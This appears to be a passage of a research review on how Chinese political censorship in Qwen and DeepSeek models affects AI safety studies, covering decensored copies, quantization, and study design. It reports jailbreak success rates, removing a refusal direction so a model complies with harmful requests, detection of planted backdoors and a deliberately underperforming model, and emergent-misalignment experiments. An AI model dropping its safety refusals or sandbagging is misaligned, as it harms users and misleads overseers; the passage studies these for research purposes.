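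*SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark of how well models gather information, reports a related problem. Qwen3-235B-A22B covered relatively little of the material in Wikipedia articles on Chinese history, largely because of Alibaba Cloud's content filter, which blocked every step on Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. Chinese history accounted for 97.9 per cent of all the blocks the model encountered. If the researchers had not noticed the blocks, the low score would have looked like a sign that the model was bad at searching.

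Downloaded weights produce no filter errors to alert the researcher. A false answer about Hu Yaobang looks like any other wrong answer in the results, so researchers need to label political questions before running the benchmark and report those scores separately.

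## Distilled, fine-tuned and decensored versions as replacements

A researcher could look for a version of the model without the restrictions instead of separating political questions from the rest. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues count more than 2,800 models that developers built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in October and November 2025. Some derived models are distilled, and others are decensored, meaning that a developer altered them to answer politically restricted questions. Either kind could replace the original in an experiment if it had lost the restrictions and otherwise behaved the same.

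### Thirty examples about Taiwan

DeepSeek used about 800,000 training samples to distil R1 into six smaller Qwen and Llama models. Naseh and colleagues gave these models 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. The distilled models censored almost none of them, from about 15 (0.15 per cent) for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to about 30 (0.30 per cent) for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In most of these cases, the model wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, before it refused or gave a stock answer. Most of the prompts they still censored were about Tiananmen.

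Yet in the same researchers' Taiwan experiment, adding 30 censored answers to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples made a Qwen2.5 model censor its answers to 95.5 per cent of new questions about Taiwan. Adding only ten censored answers, chosen at random, made it censor 82 per cent.

Besides censoring other Chinese subjects, the model began answering some questions about biology, chemistry and physics without first writing out its reasoning. That change would matter to anyone studying how the model reasons, even if the answers were correct.

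Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this. The model trained with 30 censored examples scored 81.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 84.6 per cent for one trained with none. The difference of 17 problems could easily be chance. On a set of difficult science questions, the model trained with the censored examples did slightly better.

The two results are compatible because a distilled model learns mainly from the answers in its training set. R1 censors answers to certain political questions, so its censorship enters the training set only if those questions are included. Censored answers made up 2.9 per cent of the Taiwan mixture, and the same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be about 23,000. DeepSeek's set probably contained far fewer, especially if it was mostly mathematics, programming and similar tasks. Naseh and colleagues think a few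 censored answers may have got in, since the remaining censorship is mostly about Tiananmen.

### Other tests of the distilled models

Cyberey and Evans found much more censorship in the same distilled models. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version openly refused 32 per cent of sensitive prompts, about a hundred times the rate Naseh and colleagues found for all forms of censorship in that model.

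*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 70-billion-parameter Llama version, which had the lowest rate of the six. The paper introduced a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. The program has the model list sensitive subjects and write six requests about each, and counts a subject as refused if at least three of the six attempts fail. In a test on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data is public, it found about 30 of the 36 subjects the model had learned to refuse.

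The distilled Llama model refused subjects in 11 of 12 categories sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and protests. The original Llama-3.3-70B refused subjects in none of them. These counts don't give a refusal rate, because the search looks for refusals and one refused subject may be enough to mark a whole category. Still, refusals on so many subjects would be surprising in a model that censors only 15 of 10,030 pointed questions.

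The prompt format may explain much of the disagreement, because it can affect whether a model writes out its reasoning. The distilled models almost always wrote out their reasoning in Naseh and colleagues' runs. Rager and colleagues examined a sample of 300 answers and found that the reasoning was blank in 96 per cent of the refusals. It was also blank in many other answers, including some that followed official positions. They found that blank reasoning made the model more likely to begin with "Sorry" even on harmless questions, although it refused only 3 of 100.

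A researcher therefore can't rely on the 0.15 to 0.30 per cent figures without testing the distilled model in the format the experiment will use. Distilled models also have a disadvantage for jailbreak research, because Li and colleagues found them consistently less safe than the Qwen and Llama models they were built on.

### Models built on Chinese ones

In July 2026 the American company CTGT reported that a finance model it had trained using DeepSeek V4 Flash did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, presents this as evidence against the fear that Chinese open models will spread Beijing's views.

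CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by 45.45 points. Each model that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's output stayed within one point of the model it was built from.

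But those models were American to begin with. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains that the company started from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and that the finance training contained nothing politically sensitive about China. The experiment tested whether DeepSeek's restrictions could spread through answers on an unrelated subject, and they didn't. The result is only weak evidence about what happens when the training includes political answers or the student starts with Chinese restrictions. CTGT plans to test a Qwen student next.

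A student model can sometimes pick up its teacher's behaviour from answers on unrelated topics. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the refusal behaviour of a Llama-2 model and a Qwen2.5 model, then used each to train students on harmless data only. The students still picked up some of the change. With Llama-2, this happened only when the alteration was strong enough, and the students then acquired roughly a quarter to a third of it. Earlier work had found such effects mainly between models that start from the same weights, which DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not.

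Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, reports research in which a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could inherit some of that model's silence on sensitive subjects. This seems to contradict CTGT's result, though different training questions or starting weights could explain the difference. Either way, CTGT's model is of little use as a replacement for Qwen, because a researcher who wants an American model without these restrictions can use GPT-OSS itself.

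Colville and colleagues, of the China Media Project, tested models from ten companies, including both original Chinese models and products built directly on their weights. They found none completely free of official Chinese guidance, which could appear as subtle slant as well as refusals. One model came from Abeja, a Japanese company that builds on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. One answer described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support Beijing's official position.

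Abeja's model also gave different answers about disputed islands depending on the name used. It described them as under Japanese control when the prompt used the Japanese name, Senkaku, but as Chinese since ancient times when the prompt added the Chinese name, Diaoyu. The model was vulnerable to a basic jailbreak, as Qwen2.5 was, so the further training seems to have left both the political slant and the thin safety training in place.

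Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded the study, and the authors are responsible for its conclusions. They write that developers "struggled to remove" the official guidance. Their evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the guidance often survives training for other purposes. Abeja, for example, wanted a small, accurate model for Japanese users, and the study doesn't show that the company tried to remove political content. The study was also qualitative and asked each question three times, so it can't measure how often these models follow the official line.

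The study also found official guidance in copies of DeepSeek that their developers advertised as uncensored. This agrees with Ko's result for the edited Qwen model, which stopped refusing questions about 1989 but still described Taiwan as part of the People's Republic.

### Perplexity's R1-1776

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues sent the model their 10,030 prompts through Perplexity's API, and it censored none of them.

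They then compared R1-1776's answers to 600 of the prompts with those of the original R1, which they had got to answer without its usual censorship. GPT-4.1 judged R1 more accurate in 58.2 per cent of cases and R1-1776 in the rest. OpenAI's o3 chose R1 in 62.5 per cent. If the two models were equally accurate, a sample of 600 would usually give a result within four points of an even split, so chance is unlikely to explain R1's lead.

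In one of its mistakes, R1-1776 called the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08. He was neither, although he signed the charter. A model trained to speak freely about dissidents may have learned what such answers usually contain without learning the facts about each person.

The comparison measured which answer the judges preferred, not how accurate either one was, and OpenAI made both judges. It also doesn't mean that users would get better information from the original R1, which normally gives these prompts a stock answer or a refusal. But an honesty researcher who switched to R1-1776 to avoid official falsehoods could end up with new errors on the same subjects.

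### The return of refusals at lower precision

R1-1776 also has a smaller version with 70 billion parameters, built on the distilled Llama model. Rager and colleagues found that this version answered a question about Tiananmen in its original 16-bit form, but an 8-bit copy refused. Developers make such copies by quantization, which rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory. The 8-bit copy refused subjects in 10 of the 12 politically sensitive categories, including the Covid pandemic, the only category that DeepSeek's own distilled version had answered.

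Rounding can undo small changes to the weights. Suppose the 8-bit format stores values in steps of 0.01, and the decensoring moved a weight from 0.052 to 0.054. Both values round to 0.05, so the copy loses the change. In symbols, with *Q* for rounding, *w* for the original weight and *δ* for the change made in training,

*Q*(*w* + *δ*) = *Q*(*w*)

whenever *δ* is too small to carry the weight across a rounding boundary. Other weights do cross one, and for them the change becomes larger than the developer intended. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* offers a similar explanation, that the model had learned a brittle way of not refusing and rounding errors broke it. This is a guess, since nobody traced the refusals to particular weights.

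Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version but for a time served customers the 8-bit one, and it fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues' count of zero is consistent with this, because they describe the model they tested as having about 700 billion parameters. Still, the name "R1-1776" alone doesn't identify a model well enough for a study. Many academic researchers use 8-bit copies to fit large models onto their hardware, so they need to repeat the political test on the exact copy they run.

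Rager and colleagues compared the two forms on 50 prompts, all taken from their search of the 8-bit copy, so the comparison favours finding refusals in that copy. They don't give a refusal rate for either form. They also caution that their method can't identify where a refusal came from. A model may refuse a subject because a developer trained it to, or because it generalised from training on something else.

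### Claims by companies that publish modified models

The largest reported reductions in censorship in newer Qwen models come from companies with an interest in the results. Interpretic AI says that its modified copy of Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to 4 of 113 questions, compared with 98 for the original. Hirundo reports that censorship in Qwen3-Coder fell from 46.6 to 4.0 per cent. Neither result had been independently replicated by 1 November, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that Interpretic had released its copy only the day before.

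Reductions this large probably aren't due to chance. A result of 4 out of 113 is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 9 per cent, far below the original's 87 per cent. The more serious uncertainty is about what the companies measured. If Interpretic used the same questions while developing its copy, the rate on new questions could be higher. A low censorship rate also doesn't show that the new answers are accurate, as R1-1776 demonstrates.

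Multiverse Computing (2026) makes similar claims for its versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, based on an internal benchmark that combines Chinese political prompts with other sensitive prompts and jailbreaks. The company compares its models' response rates with those of Llama 3. A single rate for the whole benchmark would be hard for a safety researcher to interpret, because a higher rate could mean that a model answers more political questions or that it answers more jailbreak prompts.

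### Using a modified copy in an experiment

A decensored version removes one known difference between a Chinese model and a Western one, but it introduces another that is usually undocumented. Suppose a study measures some quantity, such as the accuracy of a lie detector, on the original model and on a modified copy. The two results are roughly

original = *T* + *P*

modified = *T* + *P*′ + *M*

where *T* is the result without any political restrictions, *P* is their effect in the original, *P*′ is the part that remains in the copy, and *M* is everything else the modification changed. Subtracting one result from the other gives *P* − *P*′ − *M*, and the researcher can't tell how much of that came from the political restrictions.

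The modified copy is most useful when both models give the same result. If the test includes political questions and the copy actually answers them differently, an unchanged result suggests that the restrictions barely affected the result, unless *M* happened to cancel their effect.

If the original and decensored models give different results, the researcher needs a control copy of the original, given the same amount of further training on unrelated material. If the lie detector were 75 per cent accurate on the original, 66 per cent on the decensored version and 68 per cent on the control copy, seven of the nine points lost would come from further training in general and two from its political content. Such side effects are plausible, since Casademunt and colleagues found that training Qwen on ordinary instructions also changed how truthfully it answered political questions.

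Researchers who modify a model themselves can make this control. They usually can't make one for a version modified by a company, because they would need to know what the company trained it on and for how long. They can still compare the company's version with the original on how often it refuses harmful requests, how accurately it answers political questions and how well it does on ordinary tasks. If its safety refusals changed at all, it couldn't simply replace the original in a jailbreak study, however few political questions it censors.

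## When a result from these models carries over to others

A researcher who has no clean replacement for Qwen can still use Qwen if its political training doesn't affect her question. Many researchers face this decision. In the first half of 2026, according to Dunivin, Qwen accounted for 49.9 per cent of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single model family, so about half of that work depends on one company's post-training.

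### Bias, effect size and irrelevance

Political training can affect a study in different ways, which a simple model of the outcome helps to separate:

*y* = *a* + *τx* + *βc* + *γxc* + error

Here *y* is the outcome, such as whether the model refuses, *x* is the factor under study, and *c* is the amount of political training. If *x* and *c* rise together and *β* isn't zero, *c* is a confounder in the strict sense, and a researcher who ignores it gets a biased estimate of *τ*. If *γ* isn't zero, political training changes the size of a real effect, so an estimate from Qwen can be right for Qwen and wrong for other models. If *β* and *γ* are both zero, political training doesn't affect the outcome.

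Comparisons between models from different countries are the most prone to bias. Suppose a researcher tests whether Chinese companies train their models to be more cautious in general. Of her 100 prompts, 20 are harmless political questions. Chinese and American models each refuse 24 of the other 80, but the Chinese models refuse 16 of the political questions and the American models refuse 4. She reports refusal rates of 40 and 28 per cent, but the political questions account for the whole gap.

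Reporting political questions separately would fix that example, but models from different countries also tend to differ in training data, architecture and safety training. The result can also depend on which models are compared. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of refusals of harmful requests, moving one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, into the Chinese group lowered the main estimate from 18.4 to 13.1 points.

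Effect sizes in jailbreak research are harder to carry over to other models. Li and colleagues found that one kind of attack multiplied the success rate by 3.4 on average across the open models they tested. On ByteDance's Seed-OSS, it raised the rate from 0.6 to 96.5 per cent. A researcher who tested only Seed-OSS would correctly conclude that the attack works but would greatly overestimate how much it adds on other models. One who tested only a model that already complies with nearly everything would underestimate it. Safety training probably matters more here than political training. The remedy is to report each model's result separately, since there is no consistent bias to subtract.

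An effect can also carry over in direction but not in size. In Liu and colleagues' matched requests, asking for help organising people raised refusals by 27.1 points in the Chinese models and 14.5 points in the American ones.

Political training is most likely to be irrelevant in a study of arithmetic circuits, the groups of components that a model uses to add or multiply. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank found an overlap of only about 7 per cent between his political direction and directions for mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. This small overlap makes interference with arithmetic unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

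A circuit found in Qwen may not exist in other models, even if politics is irrelevant to it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when such findings generalise. Trott treats each model as one member of a population and asks what studying one can show about the others.

Trott studied Pythia, a family of small research models, to see when and where attention heads that attend to the previous token develop. He used nine training runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at about the same stage in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied much more. Claims about when these heads develop may therefore carry over better than claims about which layer contains them. All these models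 had the same training data and similar architectures, so the agreement is weak evidence about models as different as Qwen and GPT.

### How far political training reaches

Some researchers suspect that political training distorts general findings, including those from tasks unrelated to politics. This would require the training to change parts of the model that other tasks use, by enough to alter the results. Even then, the results would still carry over between Chinese and American models if American companies' post-training had the same effect.

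No study appears to have tested this view directly. The nearest evidence comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, which tested a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1. The company gave the model 50 programming tasks and added phrases about the customer that had no bearing on the code. Without such a phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning.

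The effect on code quality is less certain than the refusals. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each phrase, five for each task. If these were independent, the 8.2-point rise would have a margin of error of about 7 points, though repeating the same tasks probably makes the margin smaller. CrowdStrike also tested 121 combinations of phrases, so chance alone would produce about three statistically significant rises. Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong were among the phrases with significant effects, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence. But the largest reported rises are probably overestimates.

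CrowdStrike suggests, only as a possible explanation, that political training taught R1 to associate these names with something bad, and that this association made its code worse. CrowdStrike's result shows that political words can affect a non-political task, but it doesn't show how R1 behaves on prompts without such words.

A direct test would give two copies of the same base model the same post-training, add political examples for one of them, and then run both through ordinary safety experiments. Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment was a small version of this, and the censored examples made their model skip its reasoning on some science questions.

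Frank's work supports a more reassuring view, that the distortion stays within political prompts. This requires the model to restrict only recognisable subjects and the restrictions to work separately from the behaviour under study. Frank argues that four of his five models meet the second condition when the behaviour is safety refusal, because their political and safety directions are nearly perpendicular.

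*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence for the same view. It compared DeepSeek-R1 with several other models, most of them Western, on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and 100 about subjects sensitive in the United States. R1 differed clearly from the others on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones.

However, a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon didn't differ significantly on either set. If both copies had the same weights, the hosting or the prompt format must explain why only one showed the restrictions. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about what the weights do. It also tested only political questions, so it can't show whether the restrictions affect mathematics or jailbreaks. CEIAS found official messaging in Kimi's and DeepSeek's answers about other countries' politics, so researchers can't assume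 that only questions about China are affected in those models.

Casademunt and colleagues treat the restrictions as useful for research because they provide falsehoods that the experimenters didn't plant. Frank also uses censorship as a test case for how training controls what a model does with its knowledge. This works only if political restrictions resemble the hidden behaviours that researchers want to find in other models, and the model has learned the information it withholds.

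*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows why a naturally occurring test case like censorship might be worth having. The method ranks prompts by how likely they are to trigger a hidden behaviour, and is scored from 0 to 1 on how near the top it places the relevant prompts. On political censorship, it scored at most 0.54 for Qwen2.5 and at most 0.22 for a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking. It scored up to 0.94 on a Gemma model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions. The signal for censorship was also much weaker than for any of the models with planted backdoors.

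A method that scores very well on planted behaviours may therefore do much worse on a commercial model. But the low scores could partly reflect the many other changes post-training made to the Chinese models, which may hide the political signal. Researchers also have to check that the model they choose still has the behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues dropped a Llama model distilled from R1 because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1 did.

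These views can be right about different experiments. If the restrictions affect only answers to political prompts, one researcher can leave those prompts out of a jailbreak study while another builds an honesty test from them. If political training also distorts results on other prompts, leaving out the political ones won't be enough to remove the distortion.

### A result that failed to carry over

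Some researchers already limit their claims to the models they tested. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) studies how to control refusals of political persuasion, and most of its experiments used Qwen3-8B. The researchers caution that their results don't establish that the method works on other model families. They repeated some experiments on a DeepSeek distilled model, but DeepSeek built that model from Qwen, so those results add little evidence about unrelated models.

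*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which compares Qwen3-32B with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, shows that such caution is justified. Training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to have the user in the training examples ask for the bad behaviour for a legitimate reason. The paper tests whether this removes the misalignment or hides it until a prompt resembles the training examples.

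The researchers used about 5,000 computer security questions, each paired with bad advice. In one version, the user asked for the bad advice as material for a security workshop. They trained one copy of each model on its own answers and another on the other model's answers. They then asked every copy eight unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, first on their own and then with a cue about preparing a security class. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

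| Model | Source of the bad advice | Workshop version, plain question | Workshop version, question with cue | No workshop request, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 0% | 11.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 0.1% | 1.3% | 46.4% |

In GPT-4.1, the workshop request hid the misalignment only when Qwen wrote the advice, and training GPT-4.1 on its own answers eliminated the misalignment. Qwen3-32B showed little hidden misalignment whichever model wrote the advice, so a researcher who tested only Qwen might have concluded that the source of the training answers hardly matters.

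The basic effect did carry over. Without the workshop request, bad security advice made both models give misaligned answers to roughly half or more of the unrelated questions. Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful answers hid the misalignment in the American models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it did the same in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1.

These experiments don't show that censorship caused Qwen's different result. Dubiński and colleagues neither measured nor changed either model's political training. The models also learned from different answers, since each model's outside advice came from the other. The researchers also used different training procedures, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service and Qwen with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

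A second experiment makes Chinese origin an even less likely explanation. Here the models learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction in the prompt asking for them. The researchers later gave the models the same instruction with unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers:

| Comparison | Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
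|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| With DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited from training on its own answers even more than GPT-4.1 did. It is also Chinese, and the researchers trained it with the same LoRA settings as Qwen. Neither Chinese origin nor LoRA can therefore explain Qwen's result by itself. Training on written-out reasoning gave another mismatch, since it cut DeepSeek's rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent but left Qwen's at 17.0. (The paper's main text describes a weaker benefit for Qwen, which the appendix contradicts.)

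Qwen's result wasn't stable either. With a stricter filter on the training answers, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers 2.3 per cent of the time after training on its own answers and 11.5 per cent after training on GPT-4.1's. The filter had made GPT-4.1's answers less like what Qwen would normally write.

Dubiński and colleagues then measured this difference directly by ranking training answers by the probability the model assigned them. From the first of five levels, which held the most likely answers, to the fourth, the rate rose from 0.2 to 8.7 per cent in DeepSeek and from 2.7 to 15.8 per cent in Qwen. The finding carried over much better in this form than as a rule about which model wrote the answers. The paper describes the outcome both as misalignment and as obviously wrong answers, so these percentages may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

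### Planning a refusal study on Qwen

Suppose a researcher finds that removing one direction from Qwen3-8B makes it comply with harmful requests. She computed the direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and wants to claim that such a direction controls safety refusals in chat models generally. Several other explanations could account for her result:

| Check | Explanation it tests | Main cost |
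|---|---|---|
| Repeat the study on Llama-3.1-8B | The effect is peculiar to Qwen or depends on Chinese political training | A second full set of measurements |
| Examine both base models | The direction reflects subjects learned in pretraining, not trained refusal | Base models don't refuse reliably, so she mostly has to compare activations |
| Use matched political pairs | Wording or general caution explains the political refusals | Writing requests that make sense in both countries |
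| Test in English and Chinese | The result holds in only one language | Translation and twice as many answers |
| Run downloaded weights | The host's filter or hidden instructions caused the refusals | Hardware, and no access to hosted-only models |
| Use 90 pairs for each direction | The result comes from chance or a narrow choice of prompts | Writing and checking the prompts |
| Remove a random direction | Any disturbance would stop the refusals | One more run |

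Her choice of model affects which checks she can do. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) lists base versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but no base version of Qwen3-32B. At 16-bit precision, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 gigabytes, so she can run each model on a single graphics card. She records the exact version and precision of every copy.

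She then computes a safety direction from 90 harmful requests, covering several kinds of harm, and 90 harmless ones. She also computes a political direction from 90 sensitive questions and 90 ordinary questions about China. Ninety pairs meets Frank's advice to use at least 60 to 90, although the benefit of adding pairs varies by model. In his tests, going from 8 to 90 pairs narrowed the 95 per cent interval for the cosine from 0.50 to 0.27 in GLM-4-9B, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 in Qwen3-8B.

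The test needs new prompts. In one experiment, Frank's test included four of the eight Tiananmen prompts he had used to choose the strength of the intervention. His result held when he repeated the work with separate sets, but he couldn't have known beforehand that it would. The researcher therefore writes another 90 harmful requests and 90 political pairs. The pairs are matched as closely as those of Liu and colleagues, whose Chinese and foreign versions both averaged 55.5 words.

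Suppose Qwen refuses 40 of the 90 requests set in China and 15 of those set abroad, including 10 pairs where it refuses both versions. It then refuses only the Chinese version in *b* = 30 pairs and only the foreign version in *c* = 5. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 28 points, with a standard error of

SE = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

This gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 points. With only 16 pairs in the same proportions, the margin would be about 27 points, nearly as large as the gap.

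She runs each chat model unaltered, with the safety direction removed, and with a random direction removed. Removing the random direction should make little difference. When Frank removed unrelated directions from Qwen3-8B, its refusal rate of 23.6 per cent never changed by more than 2.8 points. The test set contains 90 harmful requests and 180 political ones. Running all 270 in two languages, on two models and under three conditions, produces 3,240 answers. An AI judge can label these as refusals, deflections, state-aligned answers or real help, but people need to check a sample in each language.

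A difference between English and Chinese could also come from the models being weaker, or more cautious, in any language other than English. Liu and colleagues included French in part of their study for this reason. Adding French here would require another 1,620 answers.

The base models help show where the direction came from. Each chat model started from its base model's weights, so their activations are roughly comparable, unlike those of Qwen and Llama. The researcher can compute the harmful-versus-harmless direction in the base model and remove it from the chat model. If refusals fall just as much, the chat model probably relies on a distinction learned in pretraining. This check can't isolate the effect of political training, because the base model also lacks all the other post-training.

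Suppose removing the safety direction cuts refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 20 per cent in Qwen and from 92 to 25 per cent in Llama, while Qwen's 28-point political gap stays the same. Then the effect doesn't require Chinese political training, and the claim holds for at least two model families. If the political gap disappears too, safety and political refusals probably overlap in Qwen. The Llama result would still support a broader claim about safety refusals, but a researcher couldn't call Qwen's direction purely a safety direction.

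If refusals fall only in Qwen, she has no general result and can't tell whether politics, safety training or architecture explains the difference. GLM-4-9B would be a useful third model, because it comes from a Chinese company but answered most of Frank's Chinese-language political questions accurately. If it behaved like Qwen, heavy political training would become a less likely explanation.

A smaller study could leave out the political pairs and the Chinese prompts, which would cut the number of answers from 3,240 to 540. It could still show that the direction controls refusals of harmful English requests in both models, but not whether removing it also removes Qwen's political refusals or whether the result holds in Chinese.
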